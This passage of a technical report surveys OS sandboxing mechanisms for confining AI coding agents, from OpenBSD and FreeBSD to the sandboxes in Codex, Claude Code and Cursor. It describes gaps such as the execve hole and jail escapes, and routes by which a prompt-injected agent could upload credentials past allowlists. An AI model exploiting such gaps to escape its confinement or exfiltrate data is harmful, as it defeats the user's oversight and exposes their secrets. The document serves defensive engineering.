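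FreeBSD also had fewer people available to work on Capsicum itself. In 2023 the FreeBSD Foundation acknowledged on its *capsicum internship* page that development around the framework had "died down in recent years". The foundation brought in Freeland to work on it for three months that summer.

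## Restricting programs that were not written for it

A coding agent's shell runs compilers, test suites and package managers, most of which never call pledge or cap_enter. Nobody is going to adapt all of them the way Nagy adapted Chromium. A harness could instead start them through a launcher, as Evans did with tame in 2015, but the launcher's limits would have to remain in force after execve.

### What a new program inherits

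When an OpenBSD process forks, the child has the same promises and sees the same paths as its parent. The kernel also copies the lock on the list of paths, as Beck's *kern_unveil.c* (2022) shows, so the child can't add paths if its parent couldn't.

If a process has set execpromises before it calls execve, the new program starts with those promises, and the kernel refuses to run setuid programs. Otherwise, the new program starts unpledged and, in the words of OpenBSD's manual page, "hopefully makes a new pledge soon".

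The rule for unveil is harder to establish. According to OpenBSD's manual page, the new program starts without any unveils. But SeungKang (2023), in *oki*, a launcher for OpenBSD, states that the program inherits them automatically. The kernel source shows that the two descriptions cover different cases. In version 1.260 of OpenBSD's *kern_exec.c*, from January 2025, execve works like this:

```
if the process has set execpromises:
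    the new program's promises are the execpromises
    its unveiled paths and the lock stay as they were
otherwise:
    remove the pledge
    remove all the unveiled paths and the lock
```

oki sets execpromises, so its programs do inherit the unveiled paths. The manual page covers only the other case, which is the one that applies to Chromium and the programs it starts.

OpenBSD already had this rule in version 1.228, from December 2021. However, a row of XXXs marks the code that removes the paths, and programmers use that mark for code they are unsure about. A launcher that relies on inherited unveils relies on behaviour that the manual page contradicts and that OpenBSD's developers could change without breaking any documented promise. It can rely more safely on the pledge half, because OpenBSD has a regression test for execpromises. In February 2023, that test led the developers to allow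 a system call that programs started under execpromises needed.

### A launcher for one project

Suppose Ana's harness needs to run a project's tests. Without error checks, a launcher could restrict them like this:

```c
chdir("/home/ana/project");
unveil("/home/ana/project", "rwxc");
unveil("/usr", "rx");
unveil("/bin", "rx");
unveil("/tmp", "rwc");
unveil("/dev/null", "rw");
unveil(NULL, NULL);                       /* lock the list */
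pledge(NULL, "stdio rpath wpath cpath fattr flock getpw tty proc exec");
execl("/usr/bin/make", "make", "test", (char *)NULL);
```

The first argument to pledge is NULL, so the promises apply only to `make` and the programs it starts. Those programs can run any command in /usr or /bin, but each command starts with the same limits. None of them can see Ana's SSH key, open an internet socket, or remove the restrictions.

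Some ordinary commands would stop working. The kernel would refuse to start setuid programs such as ping, which Beck's slides give as the classic example. A program that calls unveil itself, such as OpenBSD's ftp, would fail because the launcher has locked the unveil list. If a program pledges a promise that the launcher left out, its pledge call fails, and many programs then exit. Adding "error" to the launcher's promises would keep such programs running, but they might not handle the resulting errors.

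A package manager needs the network, and the launcher could allow this access only by adding the "inet" and "dns" promises. That would let every program in the build connect to any server on the internet. The SSH key would still be hidden, but a malicious package could upload the project's source code.

### What OpenBSD's developers intended

OpenBSD's 2019 slides describe unveil as something for developers to use while they write a program, not a wrapper to be "applied afterwards". The manual page calls removing parts of the file system from arbitrary programs "a dangerous concept". Someone writing a launcher usually doesn't know which files the launched program relies on.

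Yet in 2018 Beck had hoped for such a wrapper. Execpromises already worked, but he described them as "not easy to use today" and thought they needed to be combined with unveil. He sketched a pledge command that would take a list of paths, a list of promises and a program to run. One of his goals was "Pledge make build?", which would mean compiling OpenBSD itself under such limits. He thought this was still some way off.

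OpenBSD's developers planned from the start for unveil restrictions to be inherited. When unveil entered the source tree in 2018, support for passing unveils "across forks and execs" still had to be added, according to the commit message in OpenBSD's revision log. In 2019 another OpenBSD slide described the rules for exec as "still in flux". The two positions are compatible if the developers wanted a general wrapper but did not think unveil was ready to be one.

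### A media player under pledge

In May 2017, before unveil existed, OpenBSD developer Ted Unangst tried to build a wrapper so that he could play MP3 files of doubtful origin without letting a malicious one take over his account. He explains in *experiments with prepledge*, a post on his blog flak, that pledge's designers had deliberately not supported restrictions set before a program starts. So he used LD_PRELOAD to load his own code into the program.

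Before the program's main function ran, that code opened the files the user had listed and then pledged "stdio". It also replaced the library function open with a version that returned the already open descriptor for a listed file and an error for any other. A small test program could open only the listed files, and the kernel killed it when it tried to bypass the wrapper with openat.

The media player ffplay died immediately. OpenBSD's dynamic linker, which loads libraries, makes its own system calls instead of using the C library, so it bypassed the replacement for open. Unangst replaced the function that loads extra libraries with one that always failed. ffplay then died because it checked which virtual terminal was active. He faked the result, and the player went on to open the console device and query the display. When he turned the display off, it died trying to create a socket for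 sound, before it had tried to open the MP3.

He had more success with ffmpeg, a related program that converts media files. It needed the "tty" promise because a library function checked whether its input was a terminal. It also needed a fake version of access, the call that tests whether a file exists. ffmpeg then converted the MP3 to an uncompressed file, which he could send to the audio device with cat.

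Unangst concluded that a generic pledge wrapper isn't much use, because a program will do something unexpected before it gets to its real work. He thought it would be better to let ffplay set up its display and sound and then restrict it just before it decodes the file, which a launcher can't do.

### unveilro, pavo and oki

Later wrappers could use unveil, which removes the need to list every file in advance. *unveilro* (Steele, 2019) gives a program a read-only view of the file system, but lets it write to devices and create files in /tmp. A user can list further paths in a configuration file for each program. Like Unangst's experiment, unveilro relies on LD_PRELOAD, so it doesn't work with statically linked or setuid programs. By default, it also blocks programs from starting others, so it would be useless for a shell without extra configuration. Steele recommends it only as a "last resort"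 and prefers changing a program's source.

In *Pavo*, Andinus describes a program that takes the same approach as the launcher above. pavo reads a configuration file, unveils the listed paths, sets execpromises, blocks further unveil calls and runs the command. Andinus tested it on OpenBSD 6.6 and reported that it worked with echo but failed with many other commands. echo probably worked partly because OpenBSD links it statically, so it needs no library files when it starts. Andinus also warned that an attacker who could edit pavo's configuration could grant more access.

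oki takes its rules from the command line and has a feature for the library problem. Given a program, it prints an unveil rule for each library the program loads, and the user can paste these into a script. The rules include version numbers, such as "libm.so.10.1", so an upgrade can break the script. The kernel also allows only 128 file names and 128 directories per process, and Unangst counted about 50 libraries for ffplay alone. Unveiling whole library directories avoids both problems and exposes little that is secret.

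SeungKang's example for git shows how easily such rules go wrong. It grants the promises "stdio", "inet" and "error", and unveils one directory for reading and another for reading and creating files. But without "rpath", git cannot open files in either directory, even though unveil allows it. It probably couldn't load its libraries either. Because "error" is granted, the kernel wouldn't kill git, so the cause of the failure would be harder to see.

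### Running unmodified programs under Capsicum

Child processes inherit Capsicum's capability mode, so a launcher can easily make the limits last. However, most programs are difficult to run in this mode because they open files and connections by name, which it forbids.

*CapExec* (Soleimani Jadidi, Zaborski and colleagues, 2019) tries to solve this with Casper, FreeBSD's system of helper processes. An administrator writes a file that names the program and describes the resources it needs. For example, the file might allow cat to open test.txt for reading. CapExec starts a Casper service for each type of resource, then runs the program in capability mode with a set of preloaded libraries. When the program calls an ordinary function such as gethostbyaddr, the preloaded library sends the request to Casper instead.

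The method worked for cat and traceroute on FreeBSD 12.0 without changes to either program. For single files from 1 megabyte to 1 gigabyte, it added 1% to 2% to cat's running time. In a test with up to 10,000 empty files, the worst cases took more than twice as long, mainly because of the time CapExec took to set up the sandbox.

These tests were favourable because developers had already sandboxed both programs by changing their source, so the programs' needs were known. Finding those needs is usually the hard part. Soleimani Jadidi and colleagues wrote a second tool, CapCheck, that traces which library functions can lead to forbidden system calls, and these include even the function for reading a line of text. CapExec also requires the administrator to describe everything the program needs in terms of Casper's services. Listing files in advance would be impractical for a compiler, which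 opens hundreds of header files that vary with the code it is compiling.

Capsicumizer, another wrapper, also replaces library functions through LD_PRELOAD. Maste (2022) noted in *Re: curtain* that it could run the text editor gedit unmodified but doesn't work with statically linked programs.

### curtain

The most ambitious attempt to sandbox unmodified programs on a BSD system began as a copy of pledge and unveil for FreeBSD. In *curtain*, Mathieu (2022) described a kernel module and a launcher that could run most utilities and desktop applications, server programs and whole shell sessions. Mathieu was probably the developer who proposed the Capsicum patch for Chromium ten months later, since both used the name sigsys.

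This command starts a shell in a clean environment, with full access to one directory:

```
curtain -p ~/work:rwx -S
```

By default, the programs started from this shell inherit its restrictions and can't remove them. They can also read the system files that curtain makes visible by default. Barriers in the kernel stop them from signalling, debugging or sharing memory with processes outside the sandbox. If a user runs `curtain ps -ax`, ps lists only itself.

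pledge and unveil could already restrict unsuspecting programs "to some extent", Mathieu wrote, but they fell short in four ways:

| On OpenBSD | In curtain |
|---|---|
| Many small differences from normal Unix behaviour make programs fail | Programs can use more of the kernel's functions, with barriers to isolate them |
| After a process locks its unveils, it can't call unveil again, and neither can programs that inherit them | A sandboxed program can create a stricter sandbox inside its own |
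| Programs can't list the directories above an unveiled path | Programs see a filtered version of those directories |
| The kernel contains the detailed rules, including the paths that some promises allow | Configuration files contain most of the rules |

Nesting matters most for an agent. On OpenBSD, Firefox's own unveil calls would fail if a launcher had already locked the list of paths. Under curtain, the user can sandbox Firefox as a whole, and Firefox can still separate its processes from one another. The inner sandbox never gains access that the outer one lacks. If the outer sandbox makes a directory read-only, it stays read-only even if the inner one's rules allow writing.

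Missing parent directories can cause failures that are hard to trace. Firefox's failed downloads on OpenBSD are probably an example. Mathieu found that graphical programs were especially likely to have this problem.

curtain could compile the whole FreeBSD base system, a task much like Beck's "Pledge make build?". But it still needed adjustments for particular programs. Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, failed under the default settings because it has to make memory executable. Mathieu provided ten levels of permissions for such cases, with the last intended to "just work" for almost anything except access to files. Each higher level exposes more of the kernel to attack.

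The shared /tmp directory was the main source of trouble for command-line programs. Desktop programs had more problems, because they expect to exchange messages with other programs and with the display server. Some couldn't save their settings, and restricting access to the X11 display made others unstable.

Mathieu also warned users to be "very careful" about how they ran git in a confined project. One danger is hooks, which are scripts in a repository that git runs at certain points, such as before a commit. If a sandboxed program writes a hook and the developer later commits from an ordinary shell, the hook runs with all of the developer's access.

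Other FreeBSD developers questioned whether curtain needed new kernel code. Chisnall (2022), in *Re: curtain*, suggested building pledge on top of Capsicum with replacement library functions, which would expose less of the kernel. Mathieu thought supporting everything this way would take too much work because many programs are "very finicky", but called the approach worthwhile for anyone willing to do the work and wondered whether rejecting it had been a mistake. val's abandoned attempt with Firefox two years earlier supports Mathieu's concern about the amount of work. Daroussin, in *Re: curtain* (2022), called curtain complementary to Capsicum and saw uses for it in FreeBSD's ports system.

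### Directories that move

Chisnall's more serious objection was that another process can rearrange the directories while curtain is following a path. Anderson had a similar objection to path checks in general. Chisnall argued that such checks are extremely hard to get right and that mistakes in them grant access instead of refusing it. He knew of no path-based sandbox in use that had avoided such vulnerabilities.

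Mathieu agreed that curtain had this flaw. Suppose Firefox is allowed to write to ~/Downloads, and the user moves a folder from there to ~/Documents. If Firefox is looking up a path through that folder at the time, ".." can lead it into ~/Documents while curtain still applies the permissions for ~/Downloads. A sandboxed program can't gain much by moving folders itself, because it needs write access to both places. Mathieu considered the remaining risk, that someone outside the sandbox moves a folder out, barely tolerable.

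A developer working alongside an agent might do this often, for example by moving a finished build out of the project. But the attack works only if a hostile program is running inside the sandbox at the right moment, so it is much harder than reading an exposed key. A launcher can reduce the risk by copying results out instead of moving directories.

Chisnall contrasted this with Capsicum, which he said simply forbids ".." in paths. Maste (2022) corrected him in *Re: curtain*, explaining that FreeBSD now allows ".." if it leads to a directory the kernel has already visited during the same lookup. A program can therefore use some ordinary paths that the 2010 prototype rejected, but still can't climb out of the directory it was given.

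### The "execve hole"

The discussion of curtain turned into a dispute about whether pledge is a sandbox at all. Chisnall had little interest in pledge as an "enforcement mechanism" because of what he called the execve hole. If a pledged process can start another program that starts without a pledge, an attacker can use that program to escape. Preventing this would require very careful control of which executable files the process could create or read.

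Poul-Henning Kamp, another FreeBSD developer, compared pledge to an assertion, which stops a program when one of its author's assumptions turns out to be false. He had never thought of pledge as enforcement.

Mathieu replied that the enforcement was solid and the hole was "just there if you ask for it". A process without the "exec" promise can't start another program. A process with "exec" can set execpromises, and the new program can never remove them. Mathieu also pointed out that any programs it starts have the same limits.

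Mathieu's account of the mechanism matches the kernel source. An attacker who takes over a Chromium renderer can't use the hole, because renderers lack "exec". But Chisnall's criticism applies to a program that keeps "exec" and sets no execpromises, as Firefox's main process apparently does when it opens a file in LibreOffice. Mathieu acknowledged that developers leave the hole open because many programs don't work under inherited promises unless they were designed to.

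In *Re: curtain*, Webb (2022), a co-founder of the FreeBSD derivative HardenedBSD, favoured making inheritance the default but considered the choice more philosophical than technical. In June 2026, HardenedBSD (2026) posted a patch that would add a version of pledge with this behaviour. According to its draft manual page, a program started through execve keeps the pledge of the program it replaces. The page still contains many notes about unfinished work. This version would also have to deal with programs that can't tolerate inherited limits.

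In *pledge with a reëxecing process*, Unangst, writing as tedu (2025), describes a subtler form of the hole in his own web server. The server had to restart itself without dropping connections, so it needed "exec", and he used unveil to make its own program file the only one it could run. An attacker could still restart the server with different options, for example by naming /etc/passwd as its log file. He therefore moved the network code into a worker process without "exec" and left the restarting to its parent. An agent's shell can't give up "exec", since its job is to start other programs, so on OpenBSD its confinement depends on execpromises.

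## Agent projects that use these mechanisms

The few agent projects that call pledge and unveil are tiny or experimental. On FreeBSD, the developers who have described how they confine coding agents use jails, which are older and coarser than Capsicum.

### Harn's OpenBSD backend

Harn is a programming language for coordinating AI agents. Zed's *Harn* lists it among the coding agents people can run from a code editor. Its repository dates from March 2026 and had six GitHub stars and no forks by June, according to ecosyste.ms.

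Harn runs tools under a policy that sets which directories a tool may read or write and whether it may use the network. The OpenBSD code in docs.rs' *harn-vm 0.8.73* translates this policy into paths and promises:

| Part of the policy | Unveiled paths | Promises |
|---|---|---|
| Every policy | /bin, /usr and /lib (rx), /etc (r), /dev (rw) | stdio rpath proc exec |
| Workspace is read-only | The workspace (rx) | None added |
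| Workspace is writable | The workspace (rwcx) | wpath cpath dpath |
| Extra directories to read | Those directories (rx) | None added |
| Network is allowed | None added | inet dns |

Suppose Ana's policy lets the agent write to /home/ana/project but not use the network. Harn unveils the system directories and the project, and pledges "stdio rpath proc exec wpath cpath dpath". The promise "dpath" covers special files such as named pipes. Ana's SSH key is outside all of these paths.

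Harn applies the limits in the child process, just before the child executes the tool:

```
harness:  turn the policy into paths and promises
          fork
child:    unveil each path
          unveil(NULL, NULL)
          pledge(promises, NULL)
          execve(the tool)
```

In practice the harness imposes the profile, although the child technically restricts itself because it is still running Harn's code when it calls unveil and pledge. The tool's author has no influence on the limits, and the harness keeps its own access and can apply a different policy to the next tool. If either call fails, the tool doesn't start, which is stricter than Chromium's handling of a failed pledge.

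However, Harn passes NULL as the second argument to pledge, so it sets no execpromises. According to OpenBSD's kernel source, execve then removes the pledge, the unveiled paths and the lock. The tool should therefore start with all of Ana's access. Ana probably wouldn't notice, because every tool would work normally. A developer used to seccomp, whose filters survive execve, could easily make this mistake.

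Passing the promises as the second argument would fix it, but would also expose gaps in the profile. Harn doesn't unveil /tmp, where compilers often put temporary files. It also leaves out promises such as "tty" and "fattr", so any utility that pledges one of these would fail.

Harn also has a setting for whether it requires the operating system's sandbox, according to docs.rs' *harn-vm 0.8.83*. Under the "Worktree" profile, Harn uses the sandbox if there is one and otherwise warns the user and continues. Under "OsHardened", it refuses to run a tool without one. The OpenBSD code always reports that its sandbox is available, so Harn would run the tool unrestricted even under OsHardened.

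Harn has no working FreeBSD backend, only a stub that does nothing, so OsHardened refuses to run tools there. This is inconvenient but safer than what happens on OpenBSD. Harn's built-in file functions check paths on every system, but shell commands the agent runs don't go through them.

Harn changes quickly. docs.rs' *harn-vm 0.10.138* is a much later release, and the developers may have corrected the pledge call by then.

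### 198 agents on one OpenBSD machine

A developer built a harness for 198 agents on a single machine running OpenBSD 7.8, partly as a test. PulseAugur's *OpenBSD powers 198 AI agents with minimal resource footprint* quotes the beginning of the developer's Mastodon post. Each agent has its own Unix user account, and a small C program starts each job by calling chroot, unveil, pledge and execve in that order.

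The wrapper is setuid because chroot requires root privileges. OpenBSD's firewall, PF, controls which outside addresses each "department" of agents can reach, and the machine logs every system call.

The limits from pledge and unveil apply to the job only if the wrapper sets execpromises, but the new root directory and user account persist through execve regardless, and the PF firewall applies to whatever program the agent runs. Separate accounts also let ordinary file permissions stop one agent from reading another's files. PF also restricts traffic by network address, which pledge cannot do.

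The wrapper starts with root privileges, so a bug in it could give an agent control of the whole machine. The number of agents doesn't show how many jobs the machine could run at once, because idle agents use few resources.

### The ai-sandbox crate

The Rust library ai-sandbox offers sandboxing for AI tools on several operating systems. Its BSD module (docs.rs, *ai-sandbox 0.1.8*) has options for Capsicum and pledge, but neither option can run a tool in a working sandbox.

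On FreeBSD, a harness can select a Capsicum level of "Disabled", "Basic" or "Strict", but the function that starts the tool ignores the setting. It never calls cap_enter or limits a descriptor, so the tool runs with the harness's own access. Another function reports that Capsicum is available on any FreeBSD system, so a harness could select "Strict" and get no indication that the setting does nothing.

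On OpenBSD, the module calls pledge in the harness's own process before creating a child process for the tool. It never calls unveil. The default promises are "stdio", "rpath", "tmppath" and "error". Because OpenBSD removed "tmppath" in March 2026, a pledge call with these defaults fails, and the function returns an error without starting the tool.

If the call succeeded on an older version, the harness would permanently lose the ability to fork, so it could not start this tool or any later one. Adding "proc" and "exec" to the promises would not solve the problem, because the module always passes an empty string as execpromises and the tool would therefore start with permission only to exit.

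The FreeBSD half is more dangerous because it fails silently. The module's only test checks that the text of the default promises contains "stdio" and "rpath". It never starts a program, so it can pass despite these faults.

### llamafile, a model server that restricts itself

pledge works more simply when a program restricts only itself. llamafile packages a language model with the software that runs it. It is not an agent, but a harness can use it as a local model server. Its documentation page *Security* states that the server pledges "stdio inet rpath" on OpenBSD once it has started. An attacker who took over the server through a malicious model file or request could not write files or start programs.

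llamafile also has its own version of pledge for Linux, with an extra promise, "anet", that lets the server accept connections but not open them. The documentation calls this block on outgoing connections the most valuable restriction. The OpenBSD server uses "inet" instead, which allows connections in both directions. A hijacked server there could read the user's SSH key and send it away.

The option --confine-reads closes much of this gap. It uses unveil to hide everything except the program, the directories that hold the model and a few other necessary paths. It is off by default because a server would have to lock the list of visible paths before requests arrive, and the images or other files it needs often depend on the request.

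llamafile skips the sandbox entirely when it uses a graphics processor, because the drivers need access to devices that its promises don't cover. According to the documentation, this is the common case in production. On FreeBSD, the calls do nothing and llamafile runs unrestricted after logging a notice.

The documentation also warns that llamafile's sandbox protects users from attacks on the program but not from the program's author, since someone distributing a malicious copy could delete the sandboxing calls. For an untrusted copy, the documentation recommends a virtual machine or another sandbox outside the program.

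### Coding agents in FreeBSD jails

A jail gives a group of processes its own root directory, list of users and view of running processes, but the processes still share the host's kernel. Programs don't need changes to run in a jail. An administrator can put an agent in a jail with its shell, compilers and libraries, and every command the agent starts also runs in the jail.

In July 2026, tspi.at (2026) described running Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a jail with all of its approval prompts turned off. The jail has read-only mounts of the host's programs and libraries, and its own /etc directory. Codex can write to a separate home directory and the jail's temporary directories. When the author tested the jail by trying to create a file in /usr/local from inside it, the kernel refused because the file system was read-only.

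The author wanted protection from an agent that is "buggy or overly enthusiastic rather than actively malicious", so the jail provides only limited isolation. The agent reuses a user ID from the host, so it can read any file under the mounted directories that this user can read. Those directories include /usr, where the host keeps home directories, so the agent may be able to read the user's SSH keys, depending on how the disk is divided. The jail also shares the host's network connection, so a prompt injection could make the agent upload whatever it can read. The author suggests a dedicated account and a separate base system for users who need more protection.

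The article compares the jail with a separate user account, which would leave the host's processes and network settings visible, and with Docker, which the author considers mainly a tool for deploying software. It does not compare the jail directly with Capsicum, which appears only in a list of possible later improvements, for "individual helper applications that support it". That condition probably explains why the author chose a jail. The author wanted Codex to write new programs and run them without supervision, and these would not normally call cap_enter. If Codex itself entered capability mode, it could not start them by path.

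In *The Sandbox Inside the Jail*, Voss draws the same distinction for software in general. A jail confines a whole environment, such as one rented to a customer, while Capsicum confines a single process that its programmer has prepared for confinement.

wal.sh's *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents with FreeBSD Jails* describes a more elaborate arrangement that uses two small computers costing less than $400 together. The developer works on one, which holds the important credentials. The other runs a jail for each agent identity, and it cannot log in to the first over SSH. Creating a jail takes about three seconds and adds roughly 380 megabytes to the shared base system. The developer can take a snapshot of the jail's disk before a risky task and restore it afterwards.

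Claude Code runs inside these jails with --dangerously-skip-permissions, which turns off its approval prompts. The author argues that this flag is reckless on a laptop but appropriate in a jail, because the jail provides the protection instead. The argument is sound for accidental damage, since an agent that deletes everything it can reach destroys only one jail with a five-gigabyte disk quota.

The argument is weaker for data theft. The jail contains the agent's login for a code-hosting service and the credentials for its model, and a hijacked agent can read both. The article states that jails can reach only code-hosting services and package mirrors, but the firewall rules it gives allow connections to any server on ports 22, 80 and 443, so an ordinary HTTPS upload would get through.

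A companion guide, wal.sh's *Practical Agent Sandbox Configurations*, proposes tighter firewall rules that name the permitted hosts. Its setup also keeps the real model credentials in a proxy outside the jail, so the agent holds only a key for the proxy. The author had tested the proxy but had not yet loaded the new rules. Even with these rules, an agent following injected instructions could upload source code to GitHub with an attacker's login, because GitHub is a permitted host.

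The author treats the network separation between the two computers as the main barrier, rather than the jail, citing a 2025 audit that found about 50 kernel vulnerabilities through which a process could escape the jail. An agent that escaped would reach only a machine with few credentials worth stealing.

Autolycus, an adaptation of the Hermes agent, runs on FreeBSD without Linux emulation but does not use Capsicum. In the forum thread *AI Agent with long-term memory and automatic skill learning*, its developer warns that the agent can delete files or overwrite configurations and recommends running it in a virtual machine or on a separate computer.

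### WebAssembly tools

WebAssembly offers a different way to give a tool only the access it needs. It is a format for compiled programs that run inside another program, called a runtime. The code cannot make system calls itself, so it calls functions that the runtime provides. WASI is a standard set of these functions, including ones for opening files.

In wasmtime, a widely used runtime, a WASI program starts with no files, no network and no environment variables. The user grants a directory with --dir and the network with another option. The harness could grant Ana's file converter the input and output directories and leave her SSH key out of reach. This resembles passing directory descriptors to a process in capability mode, except that the runtime enforces the limit instead of the kernel. A bug in the runtime could therefore expose everything its user can access. wal.sh suggests using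 WebAssembly inside a jail as a second layer.

The guide reports tests of several such tools on FreeBSD 15.0 in June 2026:

| Tool | What it runs | Start-up time | Memory for a small program |
|---|---|---|---|
| wasmtime | Programs compiled to WebAssembly | 10 ms | 22 MB |
| Deno | JavaScript and TypeScript | 60 ms | 77 MB |
| Pyodide | Python compiled to WebAssembly | About 2 s | 226 MB |

wasmtime can also limit how many instructions a program executes. With a budget of 50 units it stopped a test loop, and with ten million the loop finished. A small WebAssembly version of Python did not work on the machine, partly because the library needed to load it rejected FreeBSD as an unsupported platform.

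For small jobs, such as checking the style of web pages, the author preferred Deno, a JavaScript runtime that checks permissions in its own code rather than relying on WebAssembly. In one test, a script allowed to read only the website's directory could list that directory but could not read .ssh or /etc/passwd.

Tools like these suit functions that a harness author writes for one narrow purpose. They cannot replace an agent's shell, because the compilers, package managers and test suites in most projects are native programs. Pyodide, for example, can run Python's standard text-processing modules but cannot start another program.

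## What mainstream coding agents use, and why not these

OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, the code editor Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI can all run shell commands under limits that the operating system enforces. Their vendors built these sandboxes from mechanisms that macOS, Linux and Windows already had. In each case the harness chooses the limits, a launcher applies them before the command starts, and every process the command starts has the same limits.

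On macOS, all four can use Seatbelt, a sandbox in Apple's kernel. The harness writes a profile listing which files a command may read or write and which system calls it may make, then starts the command through Apple's launcher, sandbox-exec. Apple introduced Seatbelt in 2007 and deprecated it in 2016, but Chrome still depends on it, according to *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland's account of Cursor's sandbox. Cursor rejected Apple's App Sandbox, which would have required it to sign every program an agent might run. It also rejected containers, which would have limited the agent to Linux programs, and virtual machines, which started too slowly and used too much memory.

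On Linux, Codex and Claude Code use bubblewrap, a tool that can give a command its own mounts, process IDs and network interfaces through kernel features called namespaces. According to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, Codex has bubblewrap mount the whole disk read-only, mount the project again as writable, and then mount protected directories such as .git read-only on top. If the command isn't allowed to use the network, it also gets a separate network namespace with no outside connection.

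Codex and Cursor add a seccomp filter to block unsafe system calls. In April 2026, OpenAI extended Codex's network filter to block two calls that read and write another process's memory. Claude Code's filter is optional and blocks local sockets, through which a command could reach services such as Docker.

The table gives the mechanisms as of the latest available description of each. WSL2 is a Microsoft feature that runs Linux inside Windows.

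| Agent and system | Mechanism | Who writes the policy | Do child programs inherit it? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, macOS | Seatbelt | OpenAI sets defaults; users and administrators change them | Yes | May 2026 |
| Codex, Linux and WSL2 | bubblewrap and seccomp | As above | Yes | May 2026 |
| Codex, Windows | Restricted tokens, separate accounts and a firewall | As above | Yes | Undated, after September 2025 |
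| Claude Code, macOS | Seatbelt | Anthropic sets defaults; users, projects and administrators change them | Yes | October 2026 |
| Claude Code, Linux and WSL2 | bubblewrap, with optional seccomp | As above | Yes | October 2026 |
| Claude Code, Windows | None | – | – | October 2026 |
| Cursor, macOS | Seatbelt | Cursor generates it from workspace and administrator settings and a list of ignored files | Yes | Undated |
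| Cursor, Linux, and Windows through WSL2 | Landlock and seccomp | As above | Yes | Undated |
| Gemini CLI, macOS | Seatbelt or a container | Google sets defaults; users can supply their own | Yes | February 2026 |
| Gemini CLI, Linux | A container, optionally under gVisor, which handles system calls outside the main kernel | As above | Yes | February 2026; gVisor undated |
| Gemini CLI, Windows | Low integrity level | Google's sandbox manager | Yes | Undated |

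### Landlock

Landlock is the Linux mechanism closest to unveil. It has been part of the kernel since version 5.13, released in 2021, and a process needs no special privileges to use it. A launcher for the tests in Ana's project could work like this, leaving out /tmp, /etc and the devices a real build needs:

```
rules = landlock_create_ruleset(kinds of access to control)
landlock_add_rule(rules, /usr, read and execute)
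landlock_add_rule(rules, /home/ana/project, read, write and execute)
prctl(no new privileges)
landlock_restrict_self(rules)
execve(make test)
```

The first call lists the kinds of access that the rules will control, such as reading or creating files. Any kind it leaves out stays unrestricted. Each rule then allows some of those kinds of access to a directory and everything beneath it. The launcher identifies the directory by an open file descriptor, so the rule applies to the directory itself rather than to its path.

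The prctl call stops the process and its descendants from gaining privileges through setuid programs. Linux requires this of unprivileged users because a setuid program that can't find its files might misuse its root privileges. OpenBSD has a similar rule for programs started under execpromises.

Finally, landlock_restrict_self applies the rules to the process that calls it, and no Landlock call can restrict another process. Alhindi and Hallett explain that the process can later add stricter rules but can't remove any, that its children inherit the rules, and that files it already has open remain usable.

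The launcher's steps are nearly the same as on OpenBSD, but the limits survive execve automatically. A program inside the sandbox can also call Landlock to restrict its own processes further, up to 16 layers. On OpenBSD, a program that inherits a locked unveil list can't call unveil. Landlock hides less than unveil, though. A restricted program can't read Ana's SSH key, but it can still find out that the file exists and how large it is.

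Cursor's Linux sandbox therefore already depends on a self-restriction call. Codex's did too for a time. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) found in November 2025 that it combined Landlock with seccomp. A change in January 2026 left file restrictions to Landlock alone. But it was the vendor's launcher that restricted itself and then executed whatever command the model had requested, so programs such as make and git did not have to make the call themselves.

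On 11 March 2026, OpenAI made bubblewrap the default for Codex's sandbox. *Inside the Codex Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026) still described the Landlock version in April. Users can still select Landlock as a fallback, but only for policies that fit Codex's older, simpler model. Codex keeps using bubblewrap if a policy has a read-only or forbidden area inside a writable one.

That condition suggests why OpenAI switched. Under Landlock, a rule that makes Ana's project writable also makes its .git directory writable, and no further rule can remove that permission. To keep .git read-only, the launcher would have to grant write access separately to everything else in the project. In contrast, bubblewrap can mount .git read-only, and unveil can also restrict it to reading.

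Cursor kept Landlock and works around this limit for files that users want the agent to ignore. It maps the project into an overlay, a layered view of the file system, and replaces the ignored files with copies that Landlock makes inaccessible. Betts and colleagues report that finding and remounting these files is the slowest part of their Linux sandbox.

bubblewrap has its own drawback, because it needs permission to create namespaces. Ubuntu 24.04 and later deny this by default, according to Anthropic, and an administrator has to add an exception. Docker containers can block it too. Landlock needs no namespaces, so it can work in places where bubblewrap can't.

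### What the default profiles allow

The default profiles of both Codex and Claude Code let commands read Ana's SSH key. Commands can read almost the whole disk but write only to the project and temporary directories. Anthropic warns that the readable files include credentials and that there is no built-in list of credentials to hide. Ana would have to block reads of ~/.ssh herself.

The defaults are instead meant to stop a stolen key from leaving the machine. Codex turns off network access for commands. Claude Code sends a command's connections through a proxy outside the sandbox, which compares each host name with a list of allowed domains. The list starts empty. When a command requests a new host, Claude Code may ask the user, have a classifier model review the request, or allow it outright, depending on the permission mode. The proxy resembles Casper's network service and gives finer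 control than pledge's "inet".

This protection weakens as the user adds hosts. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can give a hijacked command somewhere to send data. By default the proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so a command might name an allowed host and reach a different one. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex gives commands unrestricted outbound access if the user turns on the network without also turning on its filtering proxy. Even without network access, a command such as cat can pass the key to the model in its output.

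All three vendors that describe protected files guard against planted git hooks, the danger Mathieu raised with curtain. Codex makes the entire .git directory read-only. Claude Code and Cursor protect only the hooks and configuration file in it, so an agent can still commit.

Codex applies its sandbox by default, while Claude Code's is off until a user or administrator enables it. Even then, it covers only shell commands. Claude Code's file-editing tools run inside the harness and follow permission rules. User-configured hooks and local MCP servers (separate programs that give the model more tools) run with the user's full access.

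A separate launcher can put all of these under one limit. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, the command `srt claude` runs all of Claude Code under Seatbelt or bubblewrap. On Linux, the launcher determines which files to protect when it starts, so it doesn't protect the hooks of a repository the agent clones later.

Vendors say they sandbox agents for convenience as well as safety. Betts and colleagues observed that people who approve many commands stop reading them carefully. Sandboxed Cursor agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. At first, the sandboxed agents kept repeating blocked commands. They recovered much better after Cursor's developers changed the output to name the restriction responsible and sometimes suggest asking for more access.

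Claude Code also lets the model request to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. Depending on the permission mode, the user or a classifier model must approve the request, or the command runs without approval. Administrators can disable these reruns. Some tools, including Docker, don't work in the sandbox, so users who need them have to exempt them.

### Building a sandbox on Windows

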